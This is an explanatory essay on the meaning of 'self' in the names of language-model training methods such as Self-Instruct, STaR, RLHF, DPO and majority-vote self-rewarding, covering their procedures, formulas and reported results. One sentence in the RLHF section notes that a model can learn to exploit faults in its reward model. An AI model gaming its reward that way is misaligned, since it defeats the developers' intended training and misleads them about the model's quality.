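# What "self" means in the names of language-model training methods: Self-Instruct, STaR, Constitutional AI, SELF-ALIGN, Self-Rewarding, SPIN and later self-play

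## What "self-" can say about a training method

A language model is a computer program that predicts text by assigning a probability to every word or word fragment (a "token") that could come next in a passage. Since 2022, researchers have published many methods for training such models under names that contain the word "self", including Self-Instruct, the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), SELF-ALIGN, Self-Rewarding Language Models and self-play fine-tuning (SPIN). Constitutional AI lacks the word in its title, but one of its steps is self-critique. In all of these methods, the model does some work that people or another model would otherwise do. That work differs greatly between methods, and a reader cannot identify it from the prefix alone.

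### How developers train a language model

Training begins with a base model, a language model trained only to predict text, usually a very large amount of it from the internet. During that training, a program compares the model's prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that word slightly more probable. A base model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. Given the line "Write a story about a frog", it may continue with more writing prompts, because such lines often appear in lists on web pages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to a mismatch between the objective of predicting the next word on a web page and that of following a user's instructions helpfully and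 safely.

Developers close the gap by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In the simplest version, the model learns to reproduce good responses to a set of prompts. Someone has to write those responses, and picking the better of two answers is often easier than writing a good one. Developers therefore also use preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one of which somebody has marked as better.

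Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs in a single stage. The developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model and track how far the model in training has moved away from it. Write x for the prompt, w for the preferred response, l for the rejected one, p for the probabilities of the model in training and p₀ for those of the frozen copy. The loss, which is the quantity that training drives down, is then

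loss = −log σ( β · [ log( p(w|x) / p₀(w|x) ) − log( p(l|x) / p₀(l|x) ) ] )

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant the developers choose; a larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy. The loss falls when the preferred response has gained more probability, relative to the copy, than the rejected one. The formula is the same whether the preferred response was chosen by a person, by a model or at random.

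Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does a similar job in two stages. In the first, people compare responses, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those comparisons by giving each response a score r. The loss for one pair is −log σ( r(x,w) − r(x,l) ), so the difference between the two scores represents the log-odds that a person will prefer w. A lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of about 88%. In the second stage, the language model generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model towards high-scoring responses. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned starting model, because a model trained this way can learn to exploit faults in the reward model.

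Comparing responses by hand costs money, so developers often prompt a language model to score or compare them instead, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge ("LLM" is short for large language model). Google Cloud's *Vertex AI glossary* describes a commercial example, an "autorater" that picks the better of two models' responses to a prompt. Google claims it performs about as well as human raters. In distillation, a model replaces the human writer. Developers train one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. For example, a company might have its largest model answer a hundred thousand questions and then fine-tune a small, cheap model on the answers.

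The last term is the checkpoint, the saved parameters of a model at one point in training. Developers save many checkpoints during a run, so "the model itself" can refer to more than one set of parameters. For example, the checkpoint that generates a batch of training data has different parameters from the checkpoint that results from training on that batch.

### The grammar of the prefix

Dictionaries divide the uses of "self-" differently. The American Heritage Dictionary lists two senses, "oneself; itself" (self-control) and "automatic" (self-loading). Affixes, an online dictionary of word parts, has two broad groups along similar lines, with a warning that the boundary between them is indistinct. Dictionary.com's entry for *self* has a longer list, which includes "independent" as a separate meaning (self-government).

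Four uses of "self-" matter for the names of training methods. A self-portrait is reflexive, since the painter and the sitter are the same person. A self-taught pianist learned without a teacher, though someone else may have composed the pieces and built the piano. A self-cleaning oven cleans automatically. A territory with self-rule governs itself.

Linguists have found that "self-" compounds usually indicate both that the doer of an action is also another party to it and that someone else would normally be expected in that role. Angster (2023), in *At the boundaries of word-formation*, a survey of thirty European languages, calls this "contrastive coreference" and reports an earlier division of these compounds by which party is unexpected. In "self-criticism" it is the target, because people mostly criticise others. "Self-administration" has an unexpected doer, such as a village that manages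 without help or delegation, and "self-cleaning" belongs with this type.

Readers of a "self-" word have to work out who would otherwise do the task from what they know of the world. Angster and Gaeta (2023), in *Being itself*, give the German word for blood-pressure self-measurement, which readers understand to mean that the patient takes the reading because they know that a doctor or nurse usually does. English verbs leave just as much open. People who "self-certify" for a week of illness vouch for themselves, while retailers who self-certify vouch for their products with no outside inspector. Both examples come from Mackenzie (2021), in *Reflecting on Functional Discourse Grammar as I Self-Isolate*, who concludes that a verb of this form prompts the reader to work out an interpretation and does not fix one. He also found a politician who threatened to "self-deport" migrants, meaning that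 he would make their lives so unpleasant that they left of their own accord. The politician is the subject of that verb and the migrants are the "self", just as the engineers are the subject and the model is the "self" in "the engineers self-aligned the model".

The meaning of "self-" in the name of a machine-learning method depends on who would normally have done the work, which might be a human author, a human grader or a stronger model.

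Of the four uses, only self-rule implies an agent with standards of its own. The dictionaries do not draw this distinction; the Collins entry that Dictionary.com reproduces lists self-rule with self-defence, under "of oneself or itself". The implication comes from the verb, because to rule is to decide what the rules are. A territory whose officials diligently applied laws written abroad would not have self-rule. The other three words do not imply this. A picture can be a self-portrait whether or not the painter has exacting standards, a self-taught pianist can follow an examination board's syllabus, and the oven's manufacturer decided what temperature counts as hot enough. "Self-regulating" is a useful test because it looks like a word for government, but Affixes puts it in the automatic group. A profession that regulates itself writes its own code of conduct, while a self-regulating boiler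 holds the temperature the householder has set.

### Two older uses in machine learning

Machine learning used "self-" terms decades before language models could write exercises. The oldest in common use is self-training, for which *The Role of Pseudo-labels in Self-training Linear Classifiers on High-dimensional Gaussian Mixture* (2022) cites a 1965 paper by Scudder. Suppose people have sorted 200 emails into spam and not spam, and another 10,000 are unsorted. The developers train a classifier on the 200, run it on the rest, and keep the labels it is most confident in. In the procedure that *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes, examples join the labelled set if these "pseudo-labels" clear a threshold. A new classifier then learns from the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats. "Self" here refers to the classifier, which supplies labels for its own further training,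 although people supplied the first labels. In self-supervised learning, "self" refers to the data. A program hides part of the data, such as the next word of a sentence, and the hidden part serves as the label. Base models learn this way, without people labelling the data or the model writing it. Programs for games such as chess and Go added the term self-play, for practice against copies of the same program.

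It is easy to read too much into the technical meaning of "self-". According to the blog post *Do LMMs really train themselves?*, the philosopher Holger Lyre presented a paper in which "self-learning" explains how language models acquire a grounding in the world, and in the discussion he seemed to believe that the model adjusted its learning goal by a rule it had given itself. The post's author objected that in fill-in-the-blank training, a program picks the blanks at random, at a rate the engineers set beforehand. The post gives only one side of a seminar, and Lyre may have meant something subtler. But its author is right on the technical point, since the rule for changing the model's parameters during training does not come from the model.

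### Four senses

Four meanings of "self" are worth testing against the newer methods. In the data-source sense, the training data or feedback come from the model being trained. For example, *SELF-INSTRUCT* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned OpenAI's base model GPT-3 on exercises that GPT-3 had generated from 175 human-written tasks. In the no-human-labels sense, people do not write or grade the training examples. In the no-teacher sense, no stronger or already aligned model supplies the data ("aligned" here means, roughly, trained to behave as people want). In the agency sense, the model directs its own training by standards it holds as its own.

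The data-source sense of "self-" is reflexive, close to its meaning in "self-portrait". The no-human-labels and no-teacher senses resemble "self-taught", but the first means doing without human labelers and the second means doing without a teacher. The agency sense is that of "self-rule". The automatic use doesn't need a separate sense, because software carries out any training run once someone has started it.

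It would be convenient if the four went together, but invented cases are enough to separate them.

- A start-up has a commercial chatbot write 50,000 questions with answers and fine-tunes its own small model on them. Nobody at the start-up writes or grades an example.
- A publisher's model generates 10,000 poems, human editors mark each one as good or bad, and the publisher fine-tunes the model on the good ones.
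- Two universities own base models of equal ability. Each model generates questions and answers, and each university trains its model on the other's output.
- An engineer's script has a model generate sums and answer each of them ten times. The script keeps the most frequent answer and fine-tunes the model on the result overnight.
- A model that really did hold standards as its own applies them and requests lessons from human experts and from a stronger model.

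| Case | Data-source | No-human-labels | No-teacher | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's exercises | no | yes | no | no |
| Editors and poems | yes, for the poems | no | yes | no |
| Exchanged output | no | yes | yes | no |
| Overnight sums | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Requested lessons | no | no | no | yes |

The start-up's data contain no human labels, but they all come from someone else's model, so this is ordinary distillation. The publisher trains its model on the model's own writing but depends on its editors throughout. The overnight sums fit every sense of "self-" except agency, because the engineer still decided that the most frequent answer should count as correct. The same can be true when a paper reports that a model improved with no outside help. The last case is far-fetched for a model, but people do this routinely. An adult who decides to learn Greek and hires a tutor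 is directing her own education, even if every sentence she studies comes from the tutor.

### Five contributions

A method can be "self" in one part and not in another, so the senses of "self" are too coarse to apply to a whole method at once. Any training method needs someone to supply five things: the tasks, the responses to them, a standard for what counts as a good response, judgments of particular responses by that standard, and control of the procedure. In a school examination, likewise, somebody sets the questions, pupils answer them, the board issues a marking scheme, examiners mark the answers by it, and the board decides when the examination takes place and what follows from the marks.

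The standard and the verdicts are the easiest to confuse with each other. An examiner who marks scripts by a scheme she did not help write supplies the verdicts but not the standard. A language model that scores responses against written criteria does the same. Computer code can also deliver verdicts, as when a filter removes duplicate exercises, in which case the programmer supplies the standard.

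Of the items on this list, the data-source, no-human-labels and no-teacher senses of "self-" concern only the tasks, the responses and the verdicts. The agency sense mostly concerns the standard and the control of the procedure.

Ordinary RLHF is a useful first case because it uses the model's own responses but has no "self" in its name. Ouyang and colleagues used it to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT. People supplied the tasks. Hired labelers wrote the first prompts, because GPT-3 users did not often submit instructions; later, most prompts came from customers trying early InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website. Both people and the model supplied responses. Labelers wrote demonstrations of good behaviour for the first round of fine-tuning, which used about 13,000 prompts. After that, the model generated the responses that people ranked and those that were rewarded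 during reinforcement learning.

The standard came from the researchers and from the labelers' own judgment. The researchers screened the applicants, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. When aims conflicted, they told labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation; the same labelers would have produced different rankings if given different priorities.

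About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt at a time, which yielded between 6 and 36 preference pairs per prompt. Any two contractors agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time. The reinforcement-learning stage used 31,000 customer prompts without any human labels, and the reward model did all the scoring. The verdicts still came indirectly from the contractors, because the reward model was trained on their rankings. "Self-scoring" would therefore be a poor name for this stage, even though the reward model was itself a version of GPT-3, with 6 billion parameters, and was scoring GPT-3's responses. The researchers controlled the procedure by choosing the data, the penalty for drift and the checkpoint to keep.

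Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues stated that InstructGPT had learned the preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their labelers and themselves.

RLHF therefore fully meets the no-teacher sense, since no stronger model took part, and it meets the data-source sense for most of the responses. It fails the no-human-labels sense, and nothing in it suggests agency. Having a model write the responses is not enough for a method to be called "self-", since RLHF has done this from the beginning without the prefix.

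## Self-Instruct: a model writes its own exercises

InstructGPT depended on people to write prompts and demonstrations, and OpenAI kept that data private. Inventing a task takes creativity and solving it takes expertise, and people tend to write the same familiar kinds of task. Wang and colleagues wanted a cheaper, more openly available source of exercises, so in Self-Instruct, GPT-3 generates its own, including the answers.

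### From 175 tasks to 52,445

The researchers and their labmates wrote an initial pool of 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. A script picks eight instructions from the pool, six from the human-written seeds and two, for variety, from GPT-3's earlier output. It prints them as a numbered list under the heading "Come up with a series of tasks", ending with "Task 9:" and a blank. GPT-3, as a base model, continues the list. One instruction it generated this way was "Given a word, find out its length and its number of vowels."

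Next, the script uses GPT-3 to determine whether the new instruction is a classification task, meaning one whose answer comes from a small fixed set of labels, such as "spam" and "not spam". The prompt contains 31 seed instructions, each labelled yes or no, followed by the new one. The vowel task is not a classification task by this definition, because many pairs of numbers could be the answer.

The check decides the order in which GPT-3 generates the rest of the exercise. For most tasks the input comes first. Given some worked examples of other tasks and the vowel instruction, GPT-3 produced the input "hello" and then the output "Length = 5, Number of vowels = 2". This order works badly for classification. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, GPT-3 usually generated sentences without any, so most examples would have had the same label. For classification tasks, the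 script instead has GPT-3 generate the possible labels first and then an input to fit each one.

The last step before training is a filter. A new instruction joins the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there is below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures how far two texts contain the same words in the same order. If the texts have m and n words, and the longest sequence of words that they share (gaps allowed) has L words, then

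ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

"Given a sentence, find out its length and its number of words" shares ten of its twelve words with the vowel task and scores 0.83, so the script would discard it. "Given a word, list its vowels" scores 0.56 and would stay. Other rules remove instructions that mention images or graphs, instructions that are too long or too short, duplicate examples, and outputs that just repeat the input, but no rule checks whether an answer is correct.

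Wang and colleagues paid OpenAI about $600 to generate the data and ended up with 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples. They then paid another $338 to fine-tune GPT-3 on them. In training, the model receives the vowel instruction and the word "hello" and learns to produce the output. The pool grows over many rounds, but GPT-3 doesn't change until the fine-tuning at the end, and the fine-tuned model writes no further exercises.

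### How good the exercises were

GPT-3 was much better at inventing tasks than at doing them. One of the researchers checked 200 of the instructions, with one example for each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input was appropriate in 79%, and the output was acceptable in 58%. All three were valid in 54%. The faulty examples include one that begins "The house on fire! go!" and one that answers the instruction "What is your salary?" with a few lines of Python code.

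Training on this material nonetheless had a large effect. Wang and colleagues' main test in 2022 used the 119 language tasks in the evaluation set of the Super-NaturalInstructions benchmark. They scored each response from 0 to 100 by its ROUGE-L overlap with a reference answer. GPT-3 scored 6.8 before fine-tuning and 39.9 after. InstructGPT-001, an early version that OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8.

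The starting score of 6.8 probably makes the gain look larger than it was. GPT-3 often produced irrelevant or repetitive text and failed to stop where it should, which ROUGE-L penalises heavily. A perfect ten-word answer followed by 190 words of rambling scores less than 10. An untuned model with 11 billion parameters scored 25.7 on the same benchmark, though GPT-3 has 175 billion. Some of the improvement must therefore have come from learning the form of an answer, including where to end it. The gains on the benchmark levelled off after a few hundred instructions, which fits this explanation, though Wang and colleagues suggest this happened because their generated tasks were unlike the ones in the benchmark.

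They also wrote 252 instructions closer to what users want, such as help with emails and social media posts. Two of the researchers rated the responses without knowing which model had produced them. They found the fine-tuned GPT-3's answers acceptable 5% less often than InstructGPT-001's. Results on this test improved with more training instructions, up to about 16,000. The exact gap is somewhat uncertain because the raters had written the test, but on both tests a model trained on its own flawed output came close to one trained on human demonstrations. Later versions of InstructGPT did better than both.

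### "Almost annotation-free" and "distilled to itself"

Wang and colleagues call their method "almost annotation-free", which fits the sense of "self" that means no human labels. The "almost" accounts for the 175 seed tasks that people wrote. The seeds were few compared with the 52,445 generated tasks, but they had more influence than their number suggests because they supplied three quarters of the instructions in every task-writing prompt. They showed GPT-3 what a task looks like, and Wang and colleagues note that more diverse seeds lead to more diverse output. People graded none of the training examples, apart from a review of 200 that did not change the data.

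The Self-Instruct paper also describes the model's knowledge as "distilled to itself". The source and the target are the same model, which is the data-source sense of "self". The phrase also implies the no-teacher sense, as the paper's comparison with a parallel project, Unnatural Instructions, makes clear. In that project, Honovich and colleagues had InstructGPT-002 write the exercises. Wang and colleagues point out that this transfers knowledge from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, whereas they used a plain base model.

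Nothing in the method supports reading "self" as agency. GPT-3 wrote the tasks, using the seed tasks as a pattern, and all the responses. The researchers set the standard for the data through the seed tasks and the filter rules, and a script applied those rules. GPT-3 judged only whether each task was a classification task, and that judgment determined the order of generation, not whether the result was good enough to keep.

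### What happened when a better model wrote the answers

One experiment bears on whether GPT-3 benefited from writing its own data. Wang and colleagues kept all the instructions and inputs that GPT-3 had generated and had InstructGPT-003, the best general-purpose model available to them, write new outputs for them. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the revised data. In human ratings on the 252 user-oriented instructions, the resulting model did 10% better than the one trained on GPT-3's own outputs.

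Replacing GPT-3's own answers did not make the results worse, so those answers don't seem to have suited it especially well. On this evidence, the "self" in Self-Instruct mainly saved the researchers the expense of human writers, and it worked well enough when no better writer was available. Wang and colleagues seem to have seen it this way too, since they recommended improving the generated data with human experts or better models.

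The experiment leaves open whether a model's own answers can be an advantage. The new answers came from a different model, but they were presumably also correct far more often, which could easily have hidden a small benefit from using the model's own answers. A fair test would compare equally good answers from the two sources. Some evidence suggests that already tuned models can be sensitive to the source. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on a dataset's original solutions disrupted its style of reasoning and made it worse at the task, while fine-tuning it on its own solutions avoided this.

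Wang and colleagues also kept the tasks the same, so their experiment doesn't show who should write them. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta later provided some evidence in *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning on 5,000 generated questions. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and a program rewarded the attempts whose final answer matched an answer key. Sometimes the base model wrote the questions or the key, and sometimes they came from Qwen3-4B, a version of the same model with further training in following instructions and reasoning. Average accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks was as follows:

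| Questions written by | Answer key written by | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| no training | no training | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B | 49.5 |

When the base model's answers served as the answer key, the choice of model to write the questions made almost no difference. Using Qwen3-4B's answers instead added about seven points. Better questions helped once the key was good. When Qwen3-4B reasoned step by step before writing each question, the average rose from 49.5 to 53.4 with its own key, but only from 42.2 to 42.5 with the base model's.

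The two experiments aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-3 learned to imitate InstructGPT-003's answers word for word, while Qwen3-4B-Base wrote its own attempts and the other model's answers only decided which of them earned a reward. Wrong answers still do harm there, because they reward wrong attempts. In both experiments, a weak author did the most harm through its answers, which were also the weakest part of GPT-3's work in the quality review. But training on exercises that Qwen3-4B-Base wrote and answered entirely by itself still raised its score six points above no training, so the method does save work.

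### Alpaca and the loosening of the label

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, March 2023) started from the same 175 seed tasks but had text-davinci-003, OpenAI's own name for InstructGPT-003, write the instructions as well as the answers. The team then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small base model from Meta, on the resulting 52,000 examples. The data cost less than $500 and the fine-tuning less than $100. In a blind comparison on the Self-Instruct project's test instructions, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. They warned that the test was limited in scale and diversity, and found that Alpaca often made things up.

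This is ordinary distillation, since LLaMA contributed nothing to the data. Using a teacher also had consequences that a model trained on its own output would not face. Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's because text-davinci-003's were short. Taori and colleagues gave three reasons for banning commercial use of Alpaca, one of which was that OpenAI's terms of use prohibited developing competing models.

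Taori and colleagues were open about the change and described their data as generated "in the style of self-instruct". But they also wrote that the original paper suggests using "an existing strong language model" to generate the data. This leaves out what Wang and colleagues had stressed, that the model generating the data was the one they then trained. *Large Multimodal Models* (2023), notes from a tutorial at a computer-vision conference that June, soon defined Self-Instruct as learning from data "generated by SoTA teacher LLMs" (SoTA means state of the art).

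A practical reason for bringing in a teacher was that small models were poor at writing training data. Wang and colleagues had suspected that their method might work best for large models, which few researchers could train. *Ensemble-Instruct* (2023) found that Self-Instruct became less effective with smaller models, and *Harnessing the Power of David against Goliath* (2023) likewise reports that Alpaca's procedure struggled to produce good data when LLaMA-7B did the writing. However, after fine-tuning on only 175 human-written examples, LLaMA-7B wrote better instructions to go with existing texts than text-davinci-003 did, by that second paper's measurements. Still, for anyone with a small model and $500, it was easier to pay for a stronger model to write the data.

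Other projects used the pipeline as one part of a larger method. SELF-ALIGN and Self-Rewarding Language Models, for example, both used it to generate prompts.

### Who writes and who learns in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, using a teacher model was so common that *Evolution without Large Models* (2025) presented working without one as a departure from usual practice. It states that most self-instruct frameworks "heavily rely on powerful closed-source LLMs", and it aims to help small open models write better exercises.

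In their main experiments, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on data written by Qwen3-4B and called this "self-training". The name is defensible if the two count as one model at different stages. But Qwen3-4B had already been through training that Qwen3-4B-Base had not, and the table above shows how much difference that made. If "self-" means having no teacher, it applies only to the run in which the base model wrote both the questions and the answer key.

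The connection is looser still in Agentic Self-Instruct, which Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues developed at Meta and describe in *Autodata* (2026). Kimi-K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, receives a computer-science paper and writes a question about it, with a reference answer and a scoring rubric. Two Alibaba models, the large Qwen3.5-397B and the small Qwen3.5-4B, then attempt the question three times each. The question is kept only if the large model averages at least 65%, the small one averages below 50%, and the gap is at least 20 percentage points. Otherwise Kimi-K2.6 tries again with feedback on what went wrong. An accepted question took 6.59 rounds on average, and 80% of failures occurred because the question was too easy for the small model.

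Kulikov and colleagues train Qwen3.5-4B, which writes none of the questions but influences which ones it will study by failing at them. During reinforcement learning it also writes its own responses, which Kimi-K2.6 scores. On the harder of two test sets, its score rose from 0.366 to 0.632, compared with 0.500 after training on the same number of questions that Kimi-K2.6 had written without the loop. Kimi-K2.6 also graded the test, so the figures measure how highly the model that wrote the exercises rates the small model's answers. Kulikov and colleagues note that the strong and weak models could be one model with more or less computing time, which would partly restore the original relation, in which a model writes its own exercises. In their computer-science and legal experiments the two are separate models, yet the paper's introduction refers to "synthetic data created by the model itself".

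Recent papers categorise Self-Instruct differently. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, accurately describes the 2022 method as prompting a pretrained model with 175 seed tasks. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) mentions it when describing how students are trained on teachers' outputs, and *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation* (2026) lists it among methods in which a teacher model writes data for a student. The last two descriptions fit Alpaca better than they fit the original method. "Self-instruct" now usually refers to the procedure of showing a model a few example tasks and having it generate more. The prefix keeps only its no-human-labels sense, meaning that some model writes the exercises instead of people.

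Models are still trained on data they generated themselves, often under the name "self-distillation". *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on further training of the DeepSeek-V4 models, describes fine-tuning DeepSeek-V4-Flash to turn planning and scheduling problems into mathematical programs. Training data for this were scarce, so the developers used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to construct sets of 3,000, 10,000 and 50,000 examples through what they call "cyclic self-distillation", and chose the set of 10,000 for further cleaning. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a new textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), lists self-distillation in its table of contents under "Teacher Identity", in a different part of the chapter from the generation of training data. Wang and colleagues' name "Self-Instruct" covered both the teacher's identity and the generation of data, because the model that generated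 the data also learned from them.

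## STaR: the model writes the reasoning, people supply the answers

Self-Instruct did not check whether GPT-3's answers were correct. The Self-Taught Reasoner, or *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), can check its model's answers because it starts from questions whose answers are already in the dataset. It trains the model to write out its reasoning, called a "rationale", before it answers, which tends to make the answers better. Writing thousands of rationales by hand is expensive, so the model writes them.

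### One round of STaR

The method needs a large set of questions with answers and a few worked examples, typically ten, each with a question, a rationale and an answer. A script puts the worked examples in front of every question in the dataset, and the model continues with a rationale and an answer. The script keeps the rationale only if the model's answer matches the one in the dataset. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the rationales the script kept.

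The fine-tuned model writes the rationales for the next round. These rationales train a fresh copy of the original model, because training the same copy repeatedly could make it overfit, meaning it would learn the training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. The rounds continue until accuracy stops rising.

A model trained this way learns nothing from the questions it gets wrong, so it stops improving once it can't solve any new ones. Zelikman and colleagues address this with "rationalization". The script shows the model a failed question again with the correct answer marked, and the model writes a rationale for that answer. If the rationale ends in the correct answer, the script deletes the hint and adds the example to the training data, as if the model had solved the question unaided.

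The paper illustrates the hint with a multiple-choice question: "Where do you put your grapes just before checking out?" The choices are mouth, grocery cart, super market, fruit basket and fruit market. Suppose the model first picks "fruit market". The script discards that attempt and asks again with "(CORRECT)" printed beside "grocery cart". A suitable rationale would be that the answer should be a place where groceries go before checkout, and that a grocery cart makes the most sense for holding them. (This rationale comes from an earlier paper on step-by-step prompting, and the prompt includes it to show how to use a hint.) The training example then consists of the question without "(CORRECT)", the rationale and the answer "grocery cart".

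The filter checks only the final answer. With five choices, a guess is right about a fifth of the time, and the bad reasoning behind a lucky guess then enters the training data. Some rationales that reached the right answer merely asserted that it had the property in the question. Sampling more attempts with more randomness made bad reasoning behind right answers more common. In arithmetic, the model's written working gradually became meaningless, even though the script still checked every final answer.

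### The filter as a reward

Discarding wrong attempts has the same effect as giving them a reward of zero. Take a question x with the known answer a. The model produces a rationale r and an answer y with probability p(r,y|x). Let R(y) be 1 if y is the same as a, and 0 otherwise. The expected number of correct answers over the whole dataset is

J = Σₓ Σᵣ,ᵧ p(r,y|x) · R(y)

Training should change the model's parameters in the direction that increases J, which is its gradient, written ∇J. Since the gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p,

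∇J = Σₓ E[ R(y) · ∇ log p(r,y|x) ]

where E is the average over the rationales and answers that the model produces. The term ∇ log p(r,y|x) is the change that makes one particular rationale and answer more probable, and ordinary fine-tuning on that text makes the same change. For a correct answer, R(y) is 1 and the change counts in full. For a wrong answer, R(y) is 0 and the attempt contributes nothing, just as if the script had deleted it.

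STaR only approximates this objective. It uses one attempt per question, close to the model's most probable one, instead of averaging over all possible attempts. It also takes many training steps on the same batch of rationales. The rationalized examples match the objective less closely, because the model wrote them after being shown the answer.

### Results in 2022 and since

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a public base model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, the set of everyday questions that the grapes example comes from, GPT-J scored 72.5% after STaR, 68.8% after STaR without rationalization, and 60.0% after fine-tuning to give answers directly. GPT-3, which is 30 times larger, scored 73.0% with direct fine-tuning. In adding two numbers of up to five digits, GPT-J reached 89.5% after 16 rounds of STaR, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on sums without rationales.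 It did much worse on the school math word problems of GSM8K, where it scored 10.7%, up from 5.8% with direct training, and rationalization barely helped.

The first round works only if the model already does better than chance, since otherwise there is almost no sound reasoning for the filter to keep. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not improve this way, even in arithmetic.

Current models start out far more capable than GPT-J, and STaR seems to improve them less. In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of STaR on mathematics problems with six models. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points for Qwen-3-8B and 2.5 for Qwen-3-4B, fell by 3.3 for Qwen-3-1.7B, and changed by less than 0.2 for three Llama-3 models. They also argue that a model trained only on successful attempts becomes overconfident because its training data includes no failed ones. Their figures only partly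 support this. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.27 for Qwen-3-4B, but rose or fell by less than 0.03 for the other five models.

### What "self-taught" covers

In STaR, the model wrote all the reasoning except a few worked examples, and people supplied nearly everything else. For CommonsenseQA, crowdworkers had written the 9,741 training questions and their answers. The researchers decided to count agreement with those answers as success, used a script to check for it, and controlled the rounds of training. The model was self-taught in the same way as a student who works through a textbook with answers at the back but no worked solutions.

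The no-human-labels sense of "self" therefore fits the rationales but not the answers, except in subjects like addition, where a program can compute them. The no-teacher sense fits better, since no stronger model took part. But in rationalization, the answers were used to shape the reasoning as well as to judge it. The final CommonsenseQA model was trained on 86.7% of the questions, and a tenth of those were added through rationalization.

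Zelikman and colleagues compare STaR to expert iteration, a method in which an apprentice program learns from a slower expert program and then replaces it. They remark that the "expert" in STaR is fixed. A check against the answers serves as the expert, and it stays the same in every round, so it doesn't improve with the model but can't be corrupted by it.

### Replacing the answers with a vote

The STaR paper also suggested that the model could do without supplied answers by attempting each question several times and treating its most frequent answer as correct. Several groups built this in 2025, using reinforcement learning. For example, if a model attempts a question 32 times, 14 attempts might give the answer 204 while the other 18 are spread over a dozen different numbers. The training script then gives those 14 attempts a reward of 1 and the rest 0, whether or not 204 is right.

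Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, call their version Self-Rewarded Training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on three collections of problems and tested it on three other sets. Whichever collection they used for training, the model's peak accuracy was roughly double its accuracy before training. On two of the collections, it matched a model trained with the true answers. The third was DAPO, which has 17,398 mostly competition-level problems. On DAPO, it did as well as the model trained with true answers at first, peaked after 400 to 600 training steps at about three quarters of that model's final score, and then got much worse.

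Test-time reinforcement learning uses the same reward on the test itself. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on a test's questions, without the answers, before measuring its score. On AIME 2024, 30 hard problems from an American school competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. The gains also shrank with difficulty. On the MATH-500 benchmark, a smaller model gained 45 points on the easiest fifth of the difficulty scale and 17 on the hardest.

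A model trained on its own majority votes can become more accurate than the votes it started with. Zuo and colleagues found that, after training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average single attempt beat the original model's vote over 64 attempts on every benchmark they checked, partly because the votes improve along with the model.

In these methods, the model writes the responses and also judges them, so "self" covers more than it did in STaR. People still wrote the questions, and the researchers set the standard for judging the responses.

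### Why wrong votes can still help

On AIME 2024, the most common answer was right for only 37% of questions at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose the right answer is 3, and eight attempts give 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5 and 6. The most common answer is 2, so three wrong attempts earn a reward. The other five get 0, which is correct because they are wrong too. Five of the eight rewards are correct even though training encourages only wrong attempts, so the 92% makes the rewards look better than they are.

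Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain this more fully in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. A training step combines the rewards from a batch of questions, 256 in their main runs, into one change to the model's parameters. At usual batch sizes, a question's own rewards account for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A single wrong vote therefore does little harm, and many wrong votes do harm only if they push the model in the same direction.

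To test this, they took responses from five models and calculated which way training would move the parameters if the rewards came from votes and if they came from true answers. The two directions agreed about as well as the directions from true answers on two different sets of questions. They then corrupted the true rewards for one model. Reversing 30% of them at random left the direction intact. Reversing 20% by a common rule, which targeted the longest correct responses and the shortest wrong ones, cut agreement with the true direction from 1 to 0.29. When the rule reversed about 30%, the update pointed away from the true direction. Votes should therefore work badly where a model makes the same kind of mistake on many questions, as with a widespread misconception.

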